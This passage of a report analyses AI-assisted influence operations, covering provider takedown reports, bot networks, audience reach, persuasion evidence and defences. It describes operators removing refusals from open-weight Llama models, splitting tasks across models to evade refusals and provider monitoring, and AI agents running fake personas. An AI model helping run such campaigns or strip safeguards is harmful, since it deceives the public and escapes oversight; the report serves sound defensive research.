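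X's announcement did not show that AI ran the network. The 200 accounts made arguments similar to those in Data Center Bandwagon, where ChatGPT wrote posts, so a model may have written some of their posts too. But a person or an ordinary script can also run fake accounts, and the number of accounts is not evidence either way. Zhang (2026), in *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist*, notes that Twitter suspended another Chinese network of about 200,000 accounts in 2019, when GPT-2 was the most advanced model OpenAI had announced.

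The audience was also small. A Clemson University researcher found that most of the accounts X had blamed for opposition to data centres had no engagement (Stan, 2026, *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*).

In July, X had removed a different group of 42,000 accounts, which it described as AI chatbots. The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026) presents the removal as a campaign against automated replies and fake engagement, not against a foreign influence operation. Sunil's *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations* (2026) reports that X suspended another 13,000 accounts in October, which it linked to Iran, China and Russia. The sum of these figures would be a poor measure of AI propaganda, because it would combine spam with political activity, and accounts known to use AI with accounts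 that may not.

### What the published cases leave out

A company that provides a model can see things that a social network can't. Nimmo told Axios that OpenAI could not have connected the Chinese operation's posts on X with its Spanish articles without seeing how the operators used AI. But the company can't see what an operator does with another company's tools. The user behind No Bell also used Google's Gemini, and a Russian operation called Stop News used other companies' tools to make videos, according to OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025).

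Open-weight models are an even larger gap in what providers can see. OpenAI learned about the Chinese police's local models only because someone used ChatGPT to edit the reports. The evidence that Storm-1516 used Llama 3 did not come from a provider's records. A careful operator who uses only a local model may never appear in a report by OpenAI or Anthropic, so these reports probably overrepresent operators who were careless or preferred convenience to secrecy.

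Providers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says it reports the most notable and novel cases rather than typical misuse, so its reports make the average operator look more inventive than they probably are. Ordinary uses are harder to spot. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a grey area of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that could be harmless or part of an operation depending on context.

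The companies also have their own interests. Each published case shows the company catching someone, and OpenAI's June 2026 report concerned campaigns against data centres and against OpenAI itself. These interests don't make the findings false, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had no evidence of a shift in public opinion. But they are a reason for outside researchers to examine the accounts, as the Clemson researcher did with those X had identified.

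Operators' own reports are another weak source, because they often described their success to superiors or customers, and people whose jobs or contracts depend on success may exaggerate. But a company that closes an account early may prevent a campaign from reaching an audience it would have found later. In GZERO Media's *Generative influence*, Josh Goldstein, who co-wrote the 2023 study of language models and influence operations, warned against reading too much into OpenAI's early findings. Published cases can establish that operators use a model in a certain way, but not how common that use is.

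### How close the cases come to an autonomous campaign

People feared an autonomous system that would operate with little human help, choosing its targets, posting through its own accounts, talking to people, learning from their reactions and revising its plans. Different operations have had some of these abilities. The MEK's agent had a lasting memory and held conversations, the 2025 influence service let a model choose how personas reacted, and the Bangladeshi operator automated production and scheduling. No case published by OpenAI or Anthropic combined all of them.

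Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues devised a four-level scale that helps separate an operation's autonomy from its volume of output. The LKM network and the Bangladeshi system produced a great deal of text, but belong near the lowest level because people had fixed the message and the procedure. The 2025 service fits the second level, where accounts have distinct personas, and comes close to the third because the model chose how the accounts reacted. To reach the third level, it would also have had to change its messages and targets in response to engagement. Nothing in these cases shows a model revising a campaign's goals, which would place the campaign at the fourth level.

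The premise about other models and tools (3) therefore has partial support, because models have taken over individual steps. The agents that opened fake accounts in the campaigns reported by Frenkel, Tan and Volz did so with more autonomy than any agents OpenAI or Anthropic has described.

Anthropic has also tested whether Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, could run an influence operation by itself. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the tests, reports that the model was more capable than earlier ones but needed substantial human direction for most operational steps. It could not effectively manage personas and networks or coordinate the delivery of content on its own. The fully trained version refused the tasks from the start. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so an operator with a model that doesn't refuse may need less human help than these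 tests suggest.

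## Whether AI-made propaganda reaches people and changes what they do

Most of the influence operations that OpenAI and Anthropic have caught had small audiences, as sceptics had expected. Sceptics doubt premise (5), that AI-made propaganda reaches people and has effects that older propaganda would not have had. They argue that propagandists were never short of text, so a machine that writes more of it changes little. The record of recent elections mostly supports them. Their case is weaker for campaigns meant only to change what people talk about rather than what they believe.

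### Quantity, quality and personalisation

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) examines three common fears about generative AI: that it will produce more misinformation, better misinformation, and misinformation tailored to each reader. The paper uses "misinformation" to mean any false content, including deliberate falsehoods.

On quantity, they argued that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. False stories are already plentiful and free, yet the average internet user reads very few. Most of their readers belong to a small group of strong partisans and people who distrust institutions, who can already find as much as they want. Attention is also limited, so extra articles mainly compete for the same readers.

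The French agency's network of about 70 fake news sites fits this argument, since it published thousands of articles that hardly anyone seems to have read. But pages with few readers can still have an effect through chatbots. Audits from 2025 and 2026 found that chatbots sometimes repeat stories from little-visited sites when nothing better exists on a subject. In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier expected chatbots' mistakes to pose little risk to society and did not discuss them in detail.

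Simon, Altay and Mercier pointed out that propagandists could already make a false story look professional, and that most people would never see a version improved by AI. AI can also improve reliable news, which people read far more of. If 2 of every 100 news items a person reads are misinformation, making reliable news 1 percent more appealing leads them to read about one more reliable item. Misinformation would have to become 49 percent more appealing to gain as much. Simon, Altay and Mercier estimated that AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to have an equal effect.

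This calculation treats every item as equally important, although an extra article about the weather does nothing to correct a false story about a candidate. It also counts only articles, whereas experiments in 2025 and 2026 found that recent models persuade people better in conversation than paid human persuaders do, an ability that photo editing could not give propagandists. Neither objection affects the sceptics' other point, that few people come across the propaganda at all. Recent operations also show little sign of a leap in quality. In *Cheap Tricks*, a report for Graphika, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) found that influence operations were producing content faster and in larger quantities, and their subtitle calls this output "AI slop". They recall that researchers had expected AI to make the operations more sophisticated.

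Sceptics doubted that personalisation would make much difference, mainly because language models held no information about individual users and did nothing to improve the systems that deliver a message to a chosen person. The first reason is out of date, because both operators and ordinary assistants now keep notes on people in an external memory. But the sceptics' conclusion has held up well, since the large experiments of 2024 and 2025 found that personalisation added little or nothing.

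In a footnote, Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside chatbots that befriend people and then feed them misinformation, because the idea was still entirely speculative. Anthropic has since described an agent that held political conversations in the name of a real Iranian activist, but nobody has measured their effect. The sceptics also acknowledged that their evidence came mostly from wealthy democracies with strong news media, and that AI might do more harm elsewhere.

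### Seventy-eight election deepfakes

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, compared fears about AI disinformation with what happened in the 2024 elections. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2024), they examined every case in the magazine WIRED's database of AI use in elections around the world. They judged whether each was meant to deceive and estimated the cost of making similar content without AI.

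In 39 of the 78 cases, they found no intent to deceive. In one, a California candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to speak to voters. In the other 39 cases, a photo editor, video editor or voice actor could have produced similar content for at most a few hundred dollars per case.

The best-known example was a phone call in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* (2024), the man who made the recording said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1. A voice impersonator would have charged more, but the saving was trivial compared with the $6 million fine that the consultant behind the call faced. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a News Literacy Project count of misinformation about the American election, in which "cheap fakes", such as misleading edits and slowed-down recordings,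 appeared seven times as often as AI content.

However, the database contains only AI use that somebody noticed, and a strange video of a president is easier to notice than a well-written comment under an invented name. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the database may have many missing entries. Their method also prices one item at a time, which suits a video that everyone watches but not a campaign of individual conversations. If each message takes $2 of a person's working time, as in the earlier invented example, 10,000 conversations of ten messages each would cost $200,000. A model could write the same messages for very little. This objection to their method relies on cases from 2025 and 2026 in which operators used models to run personas and hold conversations.

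Legal and reputational risks may also explain the large share of harmless uses. *Generative Propaganda* (September 2025), a study of deepfakes separate from the similarly titled one on DC Weekly, found that influencers and political consultants made their use of AI obvious to limit these risks. A foreign operator who hides behind fake accounts has less reason to worry about them.

Kapoor and Narayanan add that successful misinformation mostly reaches people who already agree with it, so even a crude fake is enough. They think this applies best to polarised, close races where the parties reach voters equally well. Their argument is a good reason to doubt that propaganda will convert people en masse, but a weaker reason to dismiss operations that try to get existing supporters to act, as many supporters did in the petition experiments.

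### Why distribution is the bottleneck

Ben Nimmo told KQED in 2024 that an operator can generate any amount of content but will struggle without a system that puts it in front of people "in a way that seems credible". In an article that year, Goldstein and DiResta likewise warned against confusing an operator's effort with the public's attention, since fake accounts can exist without anyone reading them.

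A single post can account for much of a propaganda video's audience. In November 2025, the Russian campaign Storm-1516 released a fake video that imitated the style of Ukraine's anti-corruption bureau and claimed that investigators had found $14 million in cash. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's biggest disinformation machine isn't RT* (2025) reports that the video got 4 million views across 4,300 posts, including 1.8 million in one day from one post on X. That post accounted for at least 45 percent of the views, and the others averaged no more than about 510 each. Another thousand ordinary posts would have added fewer views than another account with a large following.

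Developments in 2026 weaken the argument but don't refute it. Models can now do some of the distribution. American officials said that agents had handled every stage of the campaigns that Frenkel and colleagues reported, from opening the accounts to coordinating their messages. But the campaigns were crude, and their new accounts still had to find followers.

An operator can also reach people through an outlet that already has an audience. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes how a small Florida newspaper published a column on the war with Iran by Ervin B. Hoskins, a freelance writer who did not exist. Hoskins was one of the invented journalists in the Iranian operation Bogus Bylines. Better writing may also have helped the operation with distribution.

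Despite the bottleneck, Nimmo warned in the same interview that operations which have failed for years can suddenly break out if nobody is looking for them.

### The Breakout Scale

Breakout is the spread of an operation's content beyond its own accounts to real audiences, media or politicians. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) divides it into six categories, which OpenAI now uses in its reports. The scale measures how far a story travels from the place where an operator first plants it.

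| Category | How far the content spreads | One of Nimmo's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It stays in one community on one platform | A Polish campaign in 2017 produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes and died out within hours |
| 2 | It reaches several communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading | A Chinese network had hundreds of accounts on three platforms, but only its own accounts reacted |
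| 3 | It spreads among several communities on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory before mainstream media covered it |
| 4 | Mainstream media report it | The Los Angeles Times included tweets from two Russian accounts in an article |
| 5 | A celebrity or politician repeats it | The musician Roger Waters called a Syrian rescue group fake, a claim that Russia had spread |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | Russian hackers' leak of Democratic Party emails led party officials to resign in 2016 |

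Operations rarely stay in Category 3, because a story that spreads on several platforms usually attracts journalists. Hostile coverage also counts as breakout if it brings the story to a new audience. Storm-1516 recently reached Category 5 when the American vice president, JD Vance, repeated one of its stories, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026).

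Nimmo designed the scale for investigators who can watch a story spread but can't measure what people think of it. It therefore ranks potential impact, and an operation can rate highly while having very little actual impact. Russia's Internet Research Agency reached Category 6 in May 2016, when it organised two opposing protests in Houston and invited people to bring guns. Fewer than a dozen protesters and about 60 counter-protesters came, and nobody was hurt. Nimmo first considered the protests a success but later doubted it, partly because outsiders did not know what the Russians had wanted.

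A low rating can also mislead, because a persona could affect 500 voters by talking with them privately for a year, even if none of its messages spread. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) proposes a framework that also covers relationships and community membership. Anthropic had called for such a framework in 2025, after it found the influence service with 100 personas.

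### From a million accounts to 300 people

A short calculation shows why reach matters so much. Let *N* be the number of accounts that are shown a message, *r* the share whose owners read it, *c* the share of readers who change their view, and *f* the share of that change that lasts. The number of people with a lasting change of view is

*N* × *r* × *c* × *f*.

Suppose a million accounts are shown a message, 2 percent of their owners read it, and 3 percent of those readers change their view. That makes 20,000 readers and 600 changed views, or 300 if half the effect fades. These figures are invented, but they give a way to compare what memory, conversation and many personas could each add.

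| Change to the example | People with a lasting change of view |
|---|---|
| None | 300 |
| A memory lets the accounts follow up, and nothing fades | 600 |
| One reader in ten has a conversation, which persuades 20 percent | 470 |
| Every reader has such a conversation | 2,000 |
| More personas reach ten million accounts | 3,000 |

Memory can at most double the total by keeping the effect from fading, unless it also makes the messages more persuasive. Conversation raises *c*. The 20 percent is close to what the best models achieved in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, but those participants were paid to talk. On a social network, probably fewer than one reader in ten would talk with a stranger's account.

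Even if every reader changed their view, the total would be only 10,000 after half the effect had faded. To persuade more people, the operator has to reach more readers. If each fake account has 50 real followers, and no two accounts share any, reaching ten million people takes 200,000 accounts, the number X found in the Chinese bot farm. Alternatively, the operator could get a few famous people to share the message, which doesn't require a language model.

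A few hundred people can still matter in an extremely close election. George W. Bush won the presidency in 2000 by carrying Florida by 537 votes. If 300 of his voters there had switched to Al Gore, the margin would have moved by 600, enough to reverse the result. But a propagandist would have had to target the right state, and the people persuaded would have had to change their votes as well as their views.

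The 300 is also the effect of the whole campaign, including what it would have achieved without AI. If hired writers had persuaded 2.5 percent of the same readers, they would have permanently changed the views of 250 people, and using the model would have added 50.

### Who saw the Russian accounts in 2016

The best real-world measurement of exposure to propaganda comes from a campaign that people wrote by hand. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users repeatedly during the 2016 presidential campaign and matched their answers to the posts that could have appeared in each person's timeline.

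The researchers estimate that at least 32 million Americans could have seen the Russian posts. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent had about 4 such posts a day in their timeline, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Over the eight months before the election, 1 percent of respondents accounted for 70 percent of exposure to the Russian posts, and 10 percent accounted for 98 percent.

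If the same concentration held in the last month, the most exposed 1 percent received about 280 Russian posts a day, while the least exposed 90 percent averaged one every eleven days. People who identified as strong Republicans received about nine times as many as Democrats and independents. Most of these Republicans probably favoured Donald Trump already, so the posts could win him few extra votes among them.

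Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Twitter accounts and changes in people's opinions, polarisation or votes. The study was not a randomised experiment and covered only Twitter, so it can't rule out a small effect or show whether the leaked Democratic emails had one. It does make a large effect from the Twitter accounts unlikely. If a model had written ten times as many posts, much of the extra material would probably have gone to the same heavily exposed partisans, because most exposure came through ordinary users who shared the posts with their followers.

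### Changing the subject

A campaign can succeed without changing anyone's mind if it gets people to talk about the topics its operators choose. Warren, Linvill and Saucier measured this for Storm-1516 in *State-sponsored agenda setting* (2026). The campaign uses narrative laundering. Its operators make up a story and place it online, then pay influencers to repeat it until ordinary users pass it on without knowing where it came from.

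The researchers, from Clemson University, studied 11 false stories that Storm-1516 released between July 2023 and December 2024. Each claimed that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, or his wife had bought something extravagant, such as yachts, a Bugatti or Cartier jewellery. Hardly anyone had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before the Cartier story, for example, and it is difficult to discuss that story without using the word "Cartier". The researchers could therefore measure what share of the posts on X that mentioned Zelenskyy also contained a story's keywords.

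For each story, they compared the week of its release and the four weeks after it with the four weeks before. They did the same with Google searches. To check whether people were just replacing one accusation with another, they had GPT-4o mini mark which of 40,000 posts about Zelenskyy implied he was corrupt. The table gives the average changes in percentage points.

| Measure | Level before | Week of release | One week later | Two weeks later |
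|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with the story's keywords | Under 0.1% | +7.6 | +0.9 | +1.6 (could be chance) |
| Posts implying corruption | 10.2% | +6.8 | −0.6 (could be chance) | −0.6 (could be chance) |
| Searches with the story's keywords, relative to all searches for Zelenskyy | 0.1% | +5.3 | +2.5 | +0.8 |

About 75,000 posts a day on X mentioned Zelenskyy, so 7.6 percent of an average week's total is roughly 40,000 posts. The rise in posts about corruption shows that the stories added to the accusations rather than just replacing older ones. Each effect was brief, but new stories kept coming. Averaged over all 78 weeks, the 11 bursts raised the share of posts that accused Zelenskyy of corruption by about one percentage point, or a tenth of its usual level. Fact-checkers answered nearly every story, often quickly, yet posts supporting the accusation outnumbered posts debunking it by more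 than 27 to 1.

Fake accounts could have written some of these posts, but the researchers found similar or larger effects when they excluded the fifth of users with the fewest followers. The rise in searches also suggests that real people saw the story, though some of them may have searched because they doubted it. GPT-4o mini's judgments matched those of human readers on 73 percent of a test sample, and it missed about two in five of the posts that the readers had marked as implying corruption. The comparison over time assumes that nothing else increased talk of corruption in the same weeks. That assumption is less safe for the general accusation than for the keywords, because ordinary news would not have led people to mention a Bugatti.

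Warren and colleagues think that studies like the one on 2016 may miss this kind of influence. That study, by Eady and colleagues, compared people who had seen more of the Russian posts with people who had seen fewer. Suppose a story lowers trust in a politician by 2 points among people who saw the original post and by 1 point among people who heard it from friends. The comparison would show an effect of only 1 point, although trust fell in both groups. This explains how a study could miss an effect, but Warren and colleagues did not measure trust or any other opinion, so they have not shown that there was one.

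Darren Linvill told Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, that Storm-1516 wants to change the conversation, partly because politicians may take it for public opinion. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman, linked to the yacht story while arguing against aid to Ukraine, though she might have opposed the aid anyway.

The study is the best evidence so far that a current influence operation has reached a large public, but it doesn't estimate how much AI contributed. Paid influencers did most of the spreading. Warren and colleagues cite one who said a Russian agent had paid him $100 to post a fake video about voter fraud. At that price, the $18,000 a small operator saved by using a language model in the earlier invented example would pay for 180 such posts.

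### False consensus and the liar's dividend

The false consensus that Schroeder and colleagues warned about would build on an older tactic, "CopyPasta", in which many accounts post the same message word for word. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (2025) connects this tactic with the illusory truth effect, the well-established finding that people are more likely to believe a claim they have heard repeatedly.

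False consensus doesn't depend on better arguments, and it partly answers the sceptics' point about quantity, because a reader who would never look at a thousand false articles may still notice that twenty commenters agree. But the comments have to appear where real people are reading, and most of the networks that OpenAI caught posting comments in bulk got almost no response. *Five Myths About Influence Operations* (2026), an analysis of 25 million tweets from seven state campaigns, lists as a myth the belief that such operations manufacture their own virality.

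Another effect is the liar's dividend, the advantage dishonest people gain when the public knows that evidence is easy to fake. A politician can then dismiss a genuine recording as AI-generated, and the denial is more believable if voters think fakes are common, even if hardly any exist. Suppose voters believe that 5 percent of recordings of politicians are fake, and that politicians deny all the fake ones and half the real ones. After a denial, voters should still think the recording is about 90 percent likely to be real. If they believe that 30 percent are fake, that likelihood falls to about 54 percent.

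Kapoor and Narayanan are sceptical about AI misinformation in general, but they count the liar's dividend, in which people dismiss real evidence as fake, among the real dangers of AI. Simon, Altay and Mercier see only limited evidence that the tactic works. They doubt that it depends on the technology, and think partisanship and trust in the politician matter more. Donald Trump questioned the authenticity of the "Access Hollywood" tape, in which he boasted about groping women, years before convincing voice clones were common. Simon, Altay and Mercier also warn that exaggerated alarm about AI can make people distrust accurate news. Language models probably contribute less to the liar's dividend than image and voice generators do, because anyone could already type a false quotation.

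### The elections of 2024 and 2026

Simon and Altay (2025) concluded in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that the large effects predicted for 2024 did not occur, and that traditional sources of influence overshadowed AI. Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that AI did not drive two of the biggest false stories at the end of the American campaign, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief. Daniel Schiff, another researcher, told PolitiFact that deepfakes seemed to stir up hostility between the parties and reinforce misleading views of candidates. Schneier and Schiff could both be right if AI content mainly deepens existing divisions.

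Models improved a great deal before the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026. In mid-October, Drozdiak (2026) reported in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* that officials and researchers feared campaigns that foreign governments had planned with ChatGPT or Claude, though it was unclear whether any were under way against the midterms. The fake video about James Talarico then showed that a false story could reach a large audience and some chatbots within a day. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many votes it or any other AI-made propaganda changed.

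Unfounded claims of electoral fraud made up a quarter of the disinformation that fact-checkers debunked in Spain's general election on 29 November, according to EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026). AI-generated videos and fake polls also targeted candidates on all sides. False claims of fraud can damage trust in the result even if they change no votes, but the number of debunked claims doesn't show how many people believed them or how many were AI-generated.

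Renée DiResta helped shape the debate in 2023 and returned to it a month before the midterms with *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026). She accepts that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question. Election surveys are unlikely to settle it, because a poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. In an electorate of one million, that is 30,000 people, a hundred times the 300 in the example above.

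## Safeguards, and what each leaves uncovered

The remaining premise (6) is that defences do not offset what language models give an operator. Goldstein and colleagues sorted possible defences by what an operator needs at each stage. They called this a kill chain, a military term for the steps of an attack that a defender can try to interrupt.

| What the operator needs | Where defenders can act | Measures on the list |
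|---|---|---|
| A model that writes realistic text | Building the model | Models that keep closer to facts; training data that leaves a detectable trace; limits on data collection and AI chips |
| Reliable access to the model | Access | Stricter rules for users; new norms on releasing models |
| Ways to distribute the text | Spread | Cooperation between platforms and AI companies; proof that a poster is a person; records of where content came from |
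| A susceptible audience | Belief | Media literacy campaigns; AI tools for readers |

They did not expect any reasonable set of measures to fully prevent propagandists from using language models, but thought several together might make an important difference. If each of the four stages independently stopped 30 percent of attempts, 24 percent would get past all of them. An operator who already had an open-weight model would face only the last two stages, and 49 percent of that operator's attempts would succeed.

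### Building the model

Developers act at this stage mainly by training models to refuse, but a request for propaganda often looks like a request for ordinary political writing. Suppose a user asks for ten short comments by parents who oppose the closure of a local school. A campaigner could want them as examples for volunteers, a teacher for a lesson, and a propagandist for ten fake accounts. The deception happens later, when the propagandist posts the comments under invented names. Nothing in the request reveals this plan, so the model can stop the propagandist only by refusing the campaigner and the teacher too.

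Dividing the work among several models makes refusals less effective, because a model that only translates comments or summarises replies may receive nothing suspicious. But an external memory can give a model much better grounds for refusing, if it supplies a persona's invented biography and approved talking points with each request.

Anyone who has the files of an open-weight model can retrain it until it stops refusing requests. Insikt Group, the research arm of the security company Recorded Future, named three versions of Llama 3 as the most likely source of Storm-1516's French articles. According to *Propaganda Forensics*, someone had removed the refusals from two of the three.

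The other measures at this stage would take longer to work. Developers could publish "radioactive" data, which would leave a detectable trace in models trained on it. Governments could restrict the collection of training data or control access to AI chips. These steps would affect only future models, and operators already have capable ones on their own machines. Making models more factual would hinder operators who want false stories but help those whose propaganda is true.

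### Access and account bans

OpenAI forbids customers to use its products for political campaigning or lobbying, or to manipulate political views, according to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a policy on severe risks. Such a rule partly avoids the problem with refusals, because investigators can judge an account by weeks of activity instead of a single request. The cases OpenAI and Anthropic have published show that this works on some operations, but they don't show how many banned operators return with a new account or switch to another company's model.

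A system with memory and tools gives these investigators more to find. If it runs on a company's model, parts of its persona files and its notes on readers pass through that company's computers. A banned operator who opens a new account and loads the same files may therefore be easy to recognise. But if an operator uses several companies' models, each company sees only part of the evidence. Goldstein and colleagues point out that social networks will also struggle to tell whether a campaign uses a language model unless AI developers help trace the text.

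This monitoring doesn't cover models that operators run on their own computers, and Musser estimated that even the best monitoring adds little to an operator's costs once an open model performs nearly as well as the monitored one. Developers could agree to release future models more carefully, but they can't recall files that people have already downloaded.

### Finding coordinated accounts

Social networks can see suspicious accounts whichever model wrote the posts. Their detectors generally flag accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent. Schroeder and colleagues expect agents with realistic photographs, varied wording and irregular posting times to get past older detectors of this kind. They still favour looking for coordination, partly because it doesn't require anyone to decide what is true. A social network could accept that a story about corruption is accurate and still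 remove two hundred fake residents who promote it.

Coordinated fake accounts are hard to tell from real people who all react to the same news. Suppose a network has ten million accounts, of which 10,000 belong to an influence operation. A detector that catches 90 percent of these but also flags 1 percent of genuine accounts will flag 9,000 fake accounts and 99,900 real ones, so only about 8 percent of its flags are correct. If the network acts only when a second, independent detector of the same accuracy also flags the account, it still catches 8,100 fake accounts and wrongly flags 999 real ones.

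Tool use can give defenders evidence beyond the text, because an operation that registers accounts and rents servers leaves traces. Using many copies of one model may also help defenders, since the agents in the simulation by Orlando and colleagues wrote far more alike than ordinary users did. Memory mostly helps the operator, because an account with a consistent two-year history looks more genuine.

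Social networks also have a financial reason not to search too hard for fake accounts. Schroeder and colleagues note that these accounts can inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. They propose compulsory monitoring with public audits, and suggest enforcing it by barring platforms that don't comply from advertising markets or app stores. They warn that governments could use such powers to punish platforms selectively.

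Even accounts that the authorities have identified can stay online. EU DisinfoLab reported on 2 December 2026 that France's media regulator, Arcom, had issued formal notices requiring Meta, Telegram and X to block accounts of Russian media and public figures under EU sanctions. The platforms had ignored earlier letters or only stopped the accounts from earning money. During Spain's November election, the regulator responsible for enforcing the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lacked the powers to press platforms to act. One in five of nearly 1,200 TikTok videos about that election spread claims of fraud.

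Requiring proof that a person is behind each account would make it much more expensive to run a thousand personas. But millions of people online lack identity documents, biometric checks threaten privacy, and operators can hijack verified accounts. Real-name rules would also endanger dissidents, so Schroeder and colleagues suggest letting people verify themselves and then post anonymously. Requiring proof would not stop the paid influencers who spread Storm-1516's stories, because they are real people.

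### Traces on 84 French websites

Investigators can also study the published text for signs of how an operator produced it. *Propaganda Forensics* examined 2,646 French articles from Storm-1516, published on 84 websites between December 2024 and December 2025. Some of the campaign's sites impersonated newspapers such as Le Monde and Ouest-France. The paper compared the Storm-1516 articles with 2,385 articles on similar subjects from the press group that owns Ouest-France.

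A language model searched the propaganda for leaked instructions and other leftovers from the writing process. It flagged 238 articles, or 9 percent, on 50 of the 84 sites. Of these, 115 contained comments on the article generated by the model that wrote it. Another 81 contained a claim to an identity, often that of an expert with more than 30 years of experience, and 42 contained stray English.

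One article included a model-generated, ten-point checklist of how well the model had followed its instructions. The instructions were to rewrite a source article in French without mentioning other media, to condemn the French and Ukrainian presidents and Ukraine's military leadership, and to speak well of Vladimir Putin. The checklist is unusually direct evidence of the operator's aims, which investigators normally have to infer from the finished text.

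Other features of the collection fit the checklist. On average, 11 percent of the sentences in a propaganda article contained a quotation, compared with 32 percent in a newspaper article. Nearly 10 percent of the propaganda articles shared more than half their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5 percent of the newspaper articles, which suggests that the propaganda reused a lot of text. But the collections differ in purpose and publisher as well as in who or what wrote them, so the instructions may not explain why the propaganda had fewer quotations. An earlier set of propaganda articles, identified in 2023, also cited few sources.

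To identify the model, the researchers used a rewriting test, which relies on the tendency of language models to change machine-written text less than human writing. They asked seven models to rewrite every article and gave each rewrite the score

1 − *d*/*L*,

where *d* is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one text into the other and *L* is the length of the longer text. If both texts have 2,000 characters and 600 changes separate them, the score is 0.7. A model from the family that wrote the propaganda should score higher on the propaganda than on the newspaper articles.

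All three of the suspected Llama models showed the expected difference between the two collections of articles. So did Mistral and a model based on it, which nobody had suspected, and Mistral showed the largest difference. Google's Gemma showed the opposite pattern, and the Chinese model Qwen showed no significant difference. The test therefore supports the attribution to Llama 3 but can't rule out Mistral. It is also a weak guide to any single article, because the difference between the collections accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation in scores.

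Parts of the method should work on other campaigns, because leaks and repeated sentences can turn up in any language. An operation that publishes more also gives investigators more chances to find them. A random sample of 20 articles from this collection would have about an 85 percent chance of containing at least one leak. A system that passes text through several models also has more instructions that could end up in print.

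However, an article without a leak may still be machine-written, and the rewriting test can compare only the models that researchers think to include. Nobody checked the leak detector against human readers, so the 9 percent is approximate. The researchers started from websites already exposed by Insikt Group and VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, so their study better demonstrates how to examine a known campaign than how to find a hidden one.

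### Labels and provenance marks

A watermark is a detectable pattern that a model leaves in its output. A provenance record is a signed note attached to a file that lists its origin and edits. OpenAI helps steer C2PA, an industry group that sets a standard for such records, and has supported bills on the subject in Florida and California.

Marks and provenance records both depend on the content's maker cooperating. An operator who runs a model privately has no reason to add a mark, and text pasted into a post loses its provenance record. A missing mark is therefore no evidence that a person wrote something.

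Provenance records are more useful for proving that content is genuine. If Ouest-France signed its articles and browsers checked the signatures, a site that copied its design could not produce a valid signature. Readers or their software would still have to notice that a valid signature was missing. Goldstein and colleagues say that building such checks into the internet's basic protocols would require extreme coordination.

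Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect, and to make clear to people when they are talking to a chatbot. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Act as adopted in 2024 applies these duties from 2 August 2026, though the European Commission later proposed giving systems already on the market longer to add the machine-readable marks.

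A covert operator who already lies about who is speaking is unlikely to obey a labeling rule, so the rule mainly affects honest publishers and the companies that supply models. A label may also do little to weaken a message. In most of the large persuasion experiments, participants knew they were talking to an AI, and it changed their opinions anyway. A label on a post also doesn't expose the account behind it. An operator may deceive readers about the identity of a persona they have known for months, even when every statement posted under that persona is true.

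### Warning the public

The last stage in the scheme is belief, where defenders try to make propaganda less effective on the people it reaches. Schroeder and colleagues recommend pre-bunking, which teaches people to recognise a manipulative technique before they encounter it. They don't report testing it against AI swarms, and evidence on related measures is mixed. In experiments by Carrella and colleagues, pop-up warnings did not remove the advantage of personality-based adverts. Conversations with a chatbot have reduced belief in conspiracy theories for months, but only among people who agreed to have them.

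Warnings about fake accounts can also do harm. Users may mistake real people for bots, and opponents can deliberately call someone a bot to discredit them. An awareness campaign may also convince the public that many comments are fake without helping anyone identify which ones.

Schroeder and colleagues also suggest an optional "AI shield", software that labels posts likely to come from a swarm and lets users hide them. Swarms could try to corrupt it by falsely reporting their opponents. A more drastic proposal is to use defensive agents that openly identify themselves and answer a campaign with accurate information. Schroeder and colleagues call this perhaps the most perilous countermeasure, because a government could use the same agents to suppress dissent. They would allow it only under independent oversight and where investigators had verified the manipulation.

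Memory and tools would make agents that counter propaganda more effective, as they do agents that spread it, but an honest defender has less freedom in using them. It can't pose as a bereaved mother to win a reader's trust. It also has to keep its replies few and precise, because a flood of automated corrections would crowd out human voices just as a flood of propaganda would.

### Whether persuasion counts as a severe risk

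AI companies also have policies that tie a model's release to its most dangerous abilities. If persuasion counts as one of these, a company has to measure it before release and may have to delay a model that is too persuasive. Otherwise, the company relies on usage rules and on catching abuse after release.

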